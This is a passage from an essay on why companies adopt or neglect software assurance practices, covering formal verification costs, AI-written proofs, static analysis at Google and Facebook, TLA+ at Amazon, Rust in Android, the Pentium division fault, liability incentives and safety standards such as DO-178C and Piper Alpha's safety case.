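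The same pattern appears in recent work. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post about testing a program verified in the proof language Lean, reports that 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the application code. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. Buyers can easily miss such limits. In October 2025, two companies announced a joint effort to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

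Specification errors are harder to deal with, and they appear to be the main problem in aviation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, which checks that a system meets its safety requirements. They trace such accidents to faults in the requirements, often with wider organisational failures behind them.

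Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not adequately addressed the risk of a false reading. Boeing could have proved that the software responded to the sensor as specified, and the aircraft would still have crashed.

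Bloomfield and Rushby add that aircraft makers check their software mainly by code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal verification. The industry's good record is therefore evidence for slow, expensive and thorough checking rather than for formal verification in particular. The record also suggests that if aircraft makers used more formal verification, it would prevent few accidents, because they already check their code so carefully. Ordinary software has more to gain, because coding errors still cause many of its failures.

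Formal methods can nevertheless help with requirements, because writing a formal specification forces people to examine what they have asked for. At Inmos, the work exposed problems in the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. Early in the seL4 project, the proof led to about 500 changes in two levels of specification, about half of which fixed errors in the algorithms or the design. But a team can get much of this benefit by writing the specification carefully, without fully proving the code correct. A formal specification can also still omit conditions that the engineers never thought of, such as a broken sensor.

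### When adoption pays

A simple rule shows how these facts bear on a company's decision. Suppose a practice has a net cost C and reduces the probability of a serious failure by Δp, and the failure would cost the company L. On average, the company gains from adopting the practice if

Δp × L > C.

If a practice costs $4 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 3%, the expected saving is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million, so the company does better without it. The practice would save more than it costs if it reduced the risk by more than four percentage points, if the loss exceeded $200 million, or if the practice cost less than $2 million.

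Much of the software industry has probably been in this position. Developers can repair most faults after release at modest cost, and ordinary testing already catches many of the errors that a proof would catch. Full verification has cost at least as much as writing the software. The rule also fits chipmakers and Facebook, which use formal methods and lose a great deal of money when their products fail. If this explanation is right, the companies that declined would have done so even with trained staff and good tools, because the practice cost more than it was worth to them.

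One good reply is that C is a net cost, so the company should subtract whatever the practice saves in testing, debugging and delay. If the $4 million practice saved $3 million of other work, its net cost would be $1 million and the company should adopt it. Inmos apparently saved at least $3 million by finishing early. Huisman and colleagues report that Amazon believes formal methods speed up its projects as well as improving their quality. But these are successful adopters, and nobody knows how many companies would see similar savings.

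Another reply is that a company judging one project at a time may miss the savings from repeated use. Suppose the practice costs $4 million on the first project but only $400,000 on each later one, a 90% reduction, which is the largest that Rockwell Collins reported. If each project brings a benefit of $2 million, the company is $400,000 behind after two projects but $1.2 million ahead after three. A manager with a budget for one project would reject the investment, even though the company would profit from it over three.

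The rule also requires a value for Δp, and the studies above do not provide one. Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that verification can remove nearly all errors of a certain kind from the verified code. They don't measure how much it would reduce an accounting software maker's chance of losing $100 million. A manager who declined to use verification because this evidence was missing may have acted reasonably and still have been wrong. The evidence is also slow to appear, because a company that runs a careful trial pays for information its competitors can use for free.

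The case that non-adoption was rational seems strong for most commercial software, at least at the prices of the time. It is weaker for widely used components such as compilers and encryption libraries, which change slowly and whose faults affect many programs. It also considers only the company's own interests, since L leaves out external harm. The first premise of the argument from software to AI is therefore only half established. The record gives good reason to think that demanding assurance can work, but it doesn't show that companies ignored a practice that would have paid for itself.

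### Proofs written by AI

The cost of writing proofs is changing quickly because AI models can now write them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that the task suits them unusually well. A model may produce nonsense, but a small, trustworthy program checks every step, rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, so nobody has to trust the model.

In 2025 the models still needed a lot of help. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Mike Dodds found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to act as its project manager. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a proof about a blockchain's rules for paying transaction fees took four person-weeks in July 2025, when such agents were much less effective.

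By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs and check for crashes. These tests show only that the inputs tried did not cause a crash, so Claude's task was to prove that no input up to a set size could. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines. That is about 900 times as many as for seL4, and the work took a few weeks.

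The guarantee is narrower than the one for seL4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers only 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V chip. Within those limits, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it may still compute the wrong answer. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, so the 123 libraries include only its successes.

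The project also avoided most of the specification bottleneck, because the fuzz tests already defined what to check. Claude went further in some cases, though still with a specification that other people had written. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it proved that the Linux kernel's version of a compression program follows the published standard. The same article says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Those bugs are direct evidence of benefit in software that developers had already tested heavily.

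Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in the result, but other companies are also attempting larger proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the complete behaviour of a Linux program compiled for x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V chips and harder to model. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The two firms combined leading AI models with expert guidance, so skilled people were still part of the cost. Zellic sells security reviews, so its announcement is also advertising.

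In the worked example, AI would make the practice worth adopting if it cut the cost below $2 million. AI may also raise the benefit. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, which makes a failure more likely for companies that leave them unfixed. If the practice reduced the risk by five percentage points instead of two, it would save $5 million on average and be worth adopting even at the original cost of $4 million.

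This offers an unusual chance to test whether cost was the main thing holding companies back. If it was, proofs of simple properties such as memory safety should now spread quickly. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, citing a wave of new companies and prominent developers who are discussing it. That is evidence of interest and some use, but binding adoption, where companies refuse to release code without a proof, is a much higher bar.

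A company that gets a proof in an afternoon still has to pay for other work, including checking what the proof covers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, modelling the system and choosing the right assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support their claim.

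Hardware can also be a constraint. *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, was developed on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, which often allowed only one AI agent to run the proof checker at a time. Someone also has to repair the proofs whenever the code or its specification changes. The developer had not yet tested whether openly available models could make these repairs, and thought that no cryptographic library in real use should depend on one company's model for them.

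## Tools, workflow and upkeep

Cost and lack of skills don't explain every case in which developers ignore a tool. In 2006 Google began running FindBugs, an open-source bug checker for Java, over its entire codebase every night. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that FindBugs found hundreds of bugs but engineers made little use of the results. Google had already set the tool up, and nobody had to learn any mathematics to use it. The problem was how the reports reached developers and how developers judged them.

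### False alarms and unreadable reports

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but 19 complained about reports that didn't explain what was wrong or how to fix it, 17 about settings, 15 about tools that didn't fit the way they worked, and 14 about the output, including false alarms and the large number of warnings. Nine found it hard to share settings or judgements about warnings with their team. The study included only people who had used such tools, so, like the surveys on formal methods, it can't explain why some companies never start using them.

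Strictly, a false alarm is a report of an error that cannot happen. Developers also dismiss correct reports they don't understand, so Google counts any report that leads to no useful action as an "effective false positive". One of its checks warned programmers who passed too many values to a function that inserts values into text. About once a week somebody complained that the check was wrong, but every time it was right, because the programmer had used a kind of placeholder the function didn't accept. The team reworded the message to name the one placeholder that worked, and the complaints stopped.

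Bessey and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe the same problem from the seller's side. They turned a research tool into a commercial product, Coverity, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In their experience, a false-alarm rate above 30% can easily lead people to ignore the tool and dismiss complicated but real errors as false alarms, which lowers their trust further. The first few reports matter most because people tend to reject the whole product if those are wrong.

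Coverity therefore aimed for a false-positive rate below 20% and dropped some analyses because users couldn't follow the reports. For years it did not look for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. They were not too difficult to find, but they were too hard to explain to many users. In some respects, the product customers could buy was weaker than the tool the researchers had built. This evidence consists of a vendor's anecdotes rather than measurements, though the vendor had a strong financial reason to find out what put customers off.

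Getting the tool to run could be hard. Customers refused to let Coverity change how they built their software, and their compilers often accepted code that broke the rules of C. When Coverity's tool rejected that code, customers blamed the tool. The company kept a full-time team on this problem alone. Few university groups could maintain such a team, and Huisman and colleagues note that most tools for formal methods are research prototypes without professional maintenance.

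Even improvements to Coverity's tool caused problems. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of roughly 2,400 reported errors when it installed a new version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. Some companies never upgraded. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release, which ruled out some better methods of analysis.

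### Moving the reports into code review

Facebook ran into the timing problem with Infer. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the Infer team first ran the tool once a night on all of the company's Android app code. The team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

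The team then ran Infer during code review, when colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Infer posted its warnings as comments alongside the human reviewers' comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms stayed the same. Facebook reported a fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer as open-source software in 2015.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A developer who gets a report about last month's code has to drop the current task and remember how the old code worked, whereas an author in the middle of a review already has the details in mind. A comment on a new change also usually reaches the person who caused the problem, while a bug on a nightly list may go to someone who has never worked on that code. Speed matters for the same reason. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to analyse a change, but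 a whole app could take more than an hour, and the reviewers might have finished by then.

This is better evidence about causes than any survey, because Facebook changed how the reports were delivered and left the analysis alone. It is still not a clean experiment. The first trial involved very few issues, and they came from existing code, whereas the later ones came from new changes. Faults in existing code may matter less. Developers surveyed at Google considered 74% of the issues flagged by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in existing code. Sadowski and colleagues explain that testing and review have usually caught the important errors by then. So some of Facebook's improvement may have come from showing developers faults that were more worth fixing. The fix rate also measures what developers do once their company has a tool, and companies that never bought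 one may have had different reasons.

Google's experience suggests that good timing is not enough. After the nightly results failed, a small team began to file bug reports by hand, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix. The team then added FindBugs to code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Developers lost confidence in FindBugs because of false alarms, and they did not all see the same results because their settings differed. Google stopped using it in code review in 2011.

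Google did better with Error Prone, a set of simple checks built into the Java compiler. The team fixed every existing case of an error in the codebase before switching on the check for it, and after that, code with the error would not compile. The team chose errors over warnings because Google's developers ignored compiler warnings. Adoption was therefore binding, and developers seem to have accepted this because Google allowed only checks that were easy to understand, easy to act on and free of false alarms. When Google surveyed developers who had received one of the team's fixes to existing code, 57% were happy to have it and 2% responded negatively.

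Checks that fall short of that standard can still appear in code review, through a platform called Tricorder, if developers find at least 90% of their reports worth acting on. Each report has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. If the share of "Not useful" clicks for a check passes 10%, the Tricorder team switches it off until its author improves it. In January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times, or roughly 5% of all clicks. To win this acceptance, Google used mostly simple checks and went without running more advanced kinds of analysis across its codebase.

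Facebook's engineers were converting the Android app so that several parts could run at once, and they asked the Infer team for help with concurrency errors, the kind that Coverity had found too hard to explain. Developers fixed more than 2,500 of these in the year to March 2018. The fix rate was about 50%, lower than for Infer's earlier reports, but the developers said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to find by other means. People will apparently put up with a difficult report if it concerns a problem they already know they have.

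Reports can also be useful outside code review. Facebook's security engineers use a tool called Zoncolan, which lists every alarm in the website's existing code. In six months they used the list to find 122 severe faults, while Zoncolan's checks during code review prevented another 211. Sorting through alarms is part of a security engineer's job, so a long list doesn't interrupt their work as it would a programmer's.

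### Proof upkeep

A static analyser can simply run again when the code changes. A proof may stop working, and then somebody has to repair it.

Suppose an auction website has a routine that returns the highest bid, and an engineer has proved that it always does. The company then decides to let people withdraw bids, so a programmer adds one line to make the routine skip withdrawn ones. When the proof checker runs again, the proof fails because the specification still requires the highest of all bids. An engineer has to find the cause, as with any failed proof.

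Here the specification is out of date. The engineer changes it to require the highest bid that hasn't been withdrawn, and someone has to decide what the routine should return if every bid has been withdrawn. The engineer then rewrites the statement that has to hold on every pass through the list, from "this is the highest bid so far" to "this is the highest remaining bid so far", and proves again that each pass preserves it. Proofs about other parts of the website may have relied on the old result, and any that used the fact that no recorded bid exceeds the displayed price will also fail. Until the engineer has repaired all of these proofs, the company can't release the one-line change with its guarantee intact, because the existing proof covers only the old version.

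Even a change that doesn't affect the specification, such as a faster way to search a list, can require a new proof. There may also be a lot of proof to repair, since a proof can be far longer than the code, as it was for seL4.

Upkeep takes more work when a product's code changes often. If the repair after each change takes one engineer a day on average, a train-control system that changes ten times a year needs ten days of repairs a year, while a website whose verified code changes ten times a day needs ten engineers working on repairs full-time. Each of Facebook's main codebases gets thousands of changes a day, and the company releases new website code several times daily. Most of those changes would not affect a verified component, but even a small share would keep a large team busy. Waiting for repairs can cost more than the engineers' salaries if a competitor releases the same feature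 first.

The tools also need upkeep because companies keep moving to new languages, libraries and frameworks. Huisman and colleagues think this is one reason the gap between research and industrial practice has not narrowed. By the time researchers can handle one technology, industry has moved on to another.

Proof upkeep did rank last among the obstacles in Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, but many respondents may never have finished a proof that needed maintaining. AI models that can write proofs can presumably repair many of them too, which would remove much of the work of upkeep. Somebody would still have to decide how the software should behave, such as what the auction site does when no bids remain.

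### TLA+ and lighter methods at Amazon

Amazon avoided most of this upkeep by checking designs instead of code. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how engineers write a model of a design in TLA+, often in a few hundred lines, and state what must always be true, for example that the system never loses data it has agreed to store. A program called a model checker then tries every possible sequence of events in the model, including crashes and lost messages, and shows the steps that lead to any violation. Because there is no proof to repair, an engineer who changes the design only has to edit the model and run the checker again.

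The first big success came with DynamoDB, a database Amazon launched in January 2012. One of its designers had already tested it extensively and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and modelled the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a fault that could lose customers' data and took at least 35 steps to trigger. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. When he later designed a feature for moving data between data centres, he added it to the same model, and the checker found a subtle bug in his first version.

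Newcombe had tried to interest colleagues in TLA+ before this, but they had almost no spare time for it. After DynamoDB, he and his co-authors had an example from their own company. They called their presentation "Debugging Designs", described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on S3, Amazon's storage service, asked for help straight away. It had been thinking of writing its own program to search for errors in a design, and TLA+ made that unnecessary. Managers began to promote TLA+ only after this second success.

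By 2015 seven teams were using TLA+, and engineers had applied it to ten large systems. Beginners got useful results in two to three weeks, some by studying in the evenings and at weekends. Newcombe and colleagues reported that all seven teams found it valuable, but Newcombe and colleagues were enthusiasts writing about teams that had chosen to try it.

Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) gave a less positive account of learning TLA+. As Amazon tried to spread the language beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with it because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The two accounts are compatible if the first users were unusually keen and had unusually hard design problems. Since 2019 Amazon has developed another language, P, in which engineers describe a system as components that send each other messages, which is close to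 how they already think about the services they build. They used P to check a redesign of S3 that guaranteed customers would always read the latest version of their data, and found several design errors early.

A checked design does not guarantee correct code, and Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the code implements the design. Amazon has since reduced this uncertainty with a tool that compares records of what a system did with what its P model allows. It also uses lighter methods that work on the code itself. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. In deterministic simulation, engineers take a system that normally runs on many computers and run it inside one controlled program, where they can choose when messages arrive and which parts fail. Huisman and colleagues similarly suggest introducing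 formal methods gradually through testing instead of promoting them as a separate technique.

Some of the growth since 2015 comes from using a much broader definition than the earlier account did. Brooker and Desai count fuzz testing and the monitoring of running systems as semi-formal methods. They also report that the steep learning curve and academic nature of many tools remain barriers, and that even deterministic simulation is new to many experienced developers who join the company.

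The methods also helped Amazon make its products faster. A team modelled how Amazon's Aurora database commits a transaction and found a safe way to cut the process from two network round trips to one and a half. Engineers had wanted to make such improvements before but were wary of introducing errors. A method that lets developers do what they already want to do is easier to promote than one that only prevents failures.

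### Rust in Android

Google's Android team reduced memory errors by adopting the programming language Rust. Developers have traditionally written operating systems in C and C++, which allow a program to use memory it has already released or to write past the end of a list. Attackers can exploit such errors to take over a device. Rust can do the same low-level work, but its compiler rejects code that might use released memory, and a Rust program stops before writing past the end of a list. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

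This guarantee is much narrower than a proof of correctness, but it needs almost no separate upkeep. The compiler checks the code at every build, so a programmer who breaks a rule finds out at once and has to fix the code before it will compile. The team also did not have to rewrite Android, because it concentrated on new code.

Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. By then Google's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the system. They had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less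 time in code review.

Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. This is the most striking figure but also the least certain, because an estimate based on one bug could easily change and researchers have had far longer to search the older code. Even if another 99 such bugs turned up in the same Rust code, its rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

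The speed comparisons are less reliable. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from heavily overlapping groups of developers, but the languages were not randomly assigned. Developers may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and keep C++ for old code that is harder to change, which would make Rust look better than it is.

Google adopted Rust for security, without knowing that it would also speed up delivery, an effect Vander Stoep calls "the biggest surprise". The faster delivery therefore cannot explain the original choice, though it makes it easier to continue. No law required the change, but Google didn't leave it entirely to individual programmers, since it invested in training and support for the language.

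### Lightweight adoption and its limits

The practices that spread mostly took little effort to adopt, addressed only part of the problem, fit into existing work and helped developers immediately. An engineer could learn TLA+ in weeks and check a design without proving anything about the code. Infer checked for certain kinds of error and reported them during existing code reviews. Rust fits this pattern less well, because Google had to train people and discovered the time savings only later.

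A practice can have most of these features and still fail. Google's third attempt with FindBugs required little effort from developers, covered only some errors and showed its reports during code review, but developers stopped trusting the reports. Google and Facebook also wrote about tools that eventually succeeded, and companies rarely publish articles about tools they abandoned. The pattern therefore describes a common route to adoption but doesn't show how often companies that take it succeed.

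By lowering the barriers, however, these companies mostly spread weaker forms of assurance than researchers had hoped for. A developer who fixes every Infer report has removed many errors but still has no proof that the app is correct. For the argument from software to AI, this means that poor tools and bad timing can be real obstacles to using a practice, and that companies can remove them, often by accepting weaker assurance.

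Amazon's full proofs don't fit the pattern. Brooker and Desai say that such proofs need significant investment, so they aren't a small or easy addition to a programmer's normal work. In 2023 Amazon introduced Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers built one version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved several security properties of it. Customers use a separate version, written in Rust, which the engineers tested against the Dafny version. Another team proved key properties of the boundary that separates customers' virtual machines from Amazon's own computers.

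Amazon seems to have paid for them because the benefit was unusually large. A fault in either component could expose customers to attack. The components were also small, so engineers had much less to prove than they would for a whole product. In a third case, engineers sped up RSA, a widely used encryption method, on one of Amazon's own processors and proved that the faster code was still correct. The changes raised throughput by up to 94%. Amazon's computers spend a large share of their time on encryption, so this proof could reduce the company's costs.

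## Incentives, liability and safety standards

Amazon paid for its proofs and received most of the benefit. For many developers, though, much of the damage from their faulty software falls on others. Skipping a safety practice can then be a company's most profitable choice, even if the practice would cost far less than the harm it would prevent.

### External harm in the adoption rule

The rule for when adoption pays, Δp × L > C, counts only the company's own loss. If E is the external harm from the same failure, the practice benefits society as a whole when

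Δp × (L + E) > C.

The practice in the earlier example cost $4 million and was worth $2 million to the company, because it reduced the chance of a $100 million loss by two percentage points. If the failure would also cost other people $300 million, the practice is worth 0.02 × $400 million, or $8 million, to society, but still $2 million to the company.

A law could change the company's decision by making it pay for some of the harm to others. The practice breaks even for the company when its own loss from a failure reaches $200 million, so it would adopt the practice if it expected to pay more than a third of the $300 million that other people would lose. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If this company were worth $150 million, then however many people the failure harmed, the practice would be worth at most $3 million to it.

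Cash machines provided an early test of whether liability affects security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson compared countries with different rules for disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differ in other ways too, but a shortage of skills or tools is unlikely to explain why the banks that spent more had more fraud.

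Users who leave their computers unprotected can also harm others. An attacker may take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Anderson describes a computer owner who would happily pay $100 to protect the machine from attack, but not even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey of the field, reports that Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000 and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like those for carbon emissions.

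### Hidden quality, early release and disclaimers

Even buyers who would pay for safer software often can't tell which software is safer. Anderson explains the result with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good or bad car will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. A software company that pays for a proof has the same problem as the owner of a good car if its customers can't tell the proof from a competitor's advertising.

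Independent evaluation could solve this, but it matters who pays. Under the Orange Book, an older American security standard, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the Common Criteria, the seller chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so the seller has a reason to look for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the system unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are not a representative sample, but they show that the threat of losing a licence did not keep every laboratory careful.

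Software companies also have an unusually strong reason to release early. A computer platform with many users attracts developers, whose programs attract more users, and customers find it expensive to switch later. A company that arrives a few months late may therefore never catch up. Anderson argues that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational in such a market. In the adoption rule, C includes the business lost through delay. If the $4 million practice delayed a release and the company lost $10 million in business as a result, the practice's total cost would be $14 million.

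Licence terms move some of the remaining loss to customers. The MIT License, which many open-source projects use, provides software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for damages. Commercial licences commonly limit what a customer can recover. Some of these terms are reasonable, since few volunteers would give away code if they had to pay for every failure. But disclaimers also weaken developers' incentive to prevent failures, because others bear losses that would have fallen on the developer.

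The law limits such disclaimers. A licence generally binds the customer who accepted it, not a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty software, and many countries don't let companies disclaim liability for injuries. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and lost data suffered by individuals, but not a business's lost profits, so it excludes much of the harm from ordinary business software.

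### Intel and the Pentium division fault

In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made division errors because a lookup table on the chip lacked some entries. The chip gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of bad publicity, and after IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked and took a $475 million charge.

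The usual incentive failures were mostly absent here. Anyone with a spreadsheet could check for the fault, and Intel could not repair the chip with a software update and paid for the replacements itself. With $475 million at stake, the $4 million practice in the example would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of failure by 0.85 percentage points.

Formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel ever since, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how its use grew from a one-off research project on the Pentium Pro to a part of product development with the Pentium 4. For the Core i7, Intel made it the main way of checking the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal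 instruction. The company entirely dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster, in which engineers list the situations they consider interesting and generate random inputs until the tests have reached most of them. Testing can never be complete here, because an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

The work took about 20 person-years. At any time the team had five to eight members, about as many as a normal testing team or slightly more. Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than from any other cluster. Full-chip tests caught two more that the team had missed. Of these five bugs, three came from incorrect specifications and two from verification the team hadn't finished in time.

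Kaivola and colleagues also explain why Intel usually applied formal verification more narrowly. When engineers add it to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few more bugs at considerable cost. Intel's projects therefore tended to use formal verification only where an uncaught fault would be especially visible and expensive. Gradually replacing the tests saves little, because testers still have to exercise the verified parts to reach situations nobody has thought of. A team saves a lot only when it stops this kind of testing for a whole component, which takes a lot of confidence in the proof.

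The Pentium fault was probably not the only cause. Inmos had verified its floating-point unit in the 1980s without suffering a comparable loss, and Intel took about 14 years to get from the fault to the Core i7, while its engineers built the tools, reusable code and experience that made the replacement possible. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of these components had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. A company with a continuing reason to avoid failures can evidently overcome skill and cost barriers that look too high in a single project.

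### How safety standards work

A safety standard can make a company do more checking than its own interests would justify. The developer first assigns the software a level, which determines which activities are required and how independent the people checking the work must be.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives covering planning, requirements, design, code and testing. For 30 of them, someone other than the author must do the checking. Level D has 26 objectives, and Level E, for software that can't affect safety, has none.

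The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose an alarm should sound when an aircraft is flying low and its landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests only have to run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also include a case where the alarm sounds and one where it doesn't. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, meaning the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: one with the aircraft low and the gear up, one with the aircraft low and the gear down, and one with the aircraft high and the gear up.

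| | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Aircraft software | Electronic safety systems in industry | Electronic systems in road vehicles |
| Levels, strictest first | A to E | 4 to 1 | D to A |
| Basis of the level | Effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it | How much the system has to reduce a risk | Severity, exposure and whether the driver can stay in control |
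| Activities | Objectives to meet | Techniques, recommended more strongly at higher levels | Techniques, as in IEC 61508, and a safety case |
| Independence at the strictest level | Separate checking for 30 of 71 objectives | Assessment by a separate organisation | Assessment from outside the responsible department |
| Enforcement | Aviation authorities, through certification | Contracts, and regulators that treat it as good practice | Mainly carmakers, through contracts with suppliers |

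IEC 61508 defines its levels by how reliable the system must be. Equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, must fail less than one time in 10 at Level 1 and less than one time in 10,000 at Level 4. Engineers can estimate such rates from past failures for valves and sensors but not easily for software, so for software the standard lists development and checking techniques instead.

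ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers typically assign Level A to rear light faults and Level D to power steering faults, because a steering failure at speed can kill people and leaves the driver little chance to react.

The greatest practical difference between DO-178C and ISO 26262 is enforcement. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until an authority has certified it, and manufacturers normally use DO-178C to show that the software is acceptable, though they may propose another way. No American or European law generally requires ISO 26262. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards that don't include it. Suppliers usually follow it because carmakers insist, and carmakers may follow it partly because ignoring it would look bad in court after an accident. Even then, the techniques it recommends aren't compulsory, so it can recommend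 formal verification without many teams using it.

Rushby points out in *Safety Cases for Certification* that standards mostly define the evidence a developer must produce and don't explain why that evidence is enough. He asks, for instance, whether full MC/DC coverage is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. A developer who doesn't know the answer can meet the coverage objective without achieving its purpose.

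### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Governments often introduce stricter rules only after people have died. Tony Barrell, then head of the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, described this pattern in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. These and other accidents led to a European directive on hazardous sites, which Britain applied in 1984 to sites on land but not to oil platforms.

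On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha, killing 167 men. Pressurised condensate had leaked from a pump that workers restarted after maintenance. The energy secretary told Parliament that Lord Cullen's public inquiry also blamed communication failures and weak management (Hansard, 1990). The platform's operator, Occidental, had already paid a fine for an earlier accident in which its system for authorising maintenance work broke down, but the fine evidently wasn't enough to make it fix the system.

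Cullen's main recommendation was that every operator prepare a safety case and have the regulator accept it. Some of the thinking behind this had been available since 1980, when a committee under J. H. Burgoyne recommended a goal-setting approach and a single safety agency. The opposition's Frank Dobson told Parliament that, according to Cullen, virtually nothing had been done about these recommendations by 1988. The energy secretary replied that the government had followed the committee's majority in leaving offshore safety with the Department of Energy.

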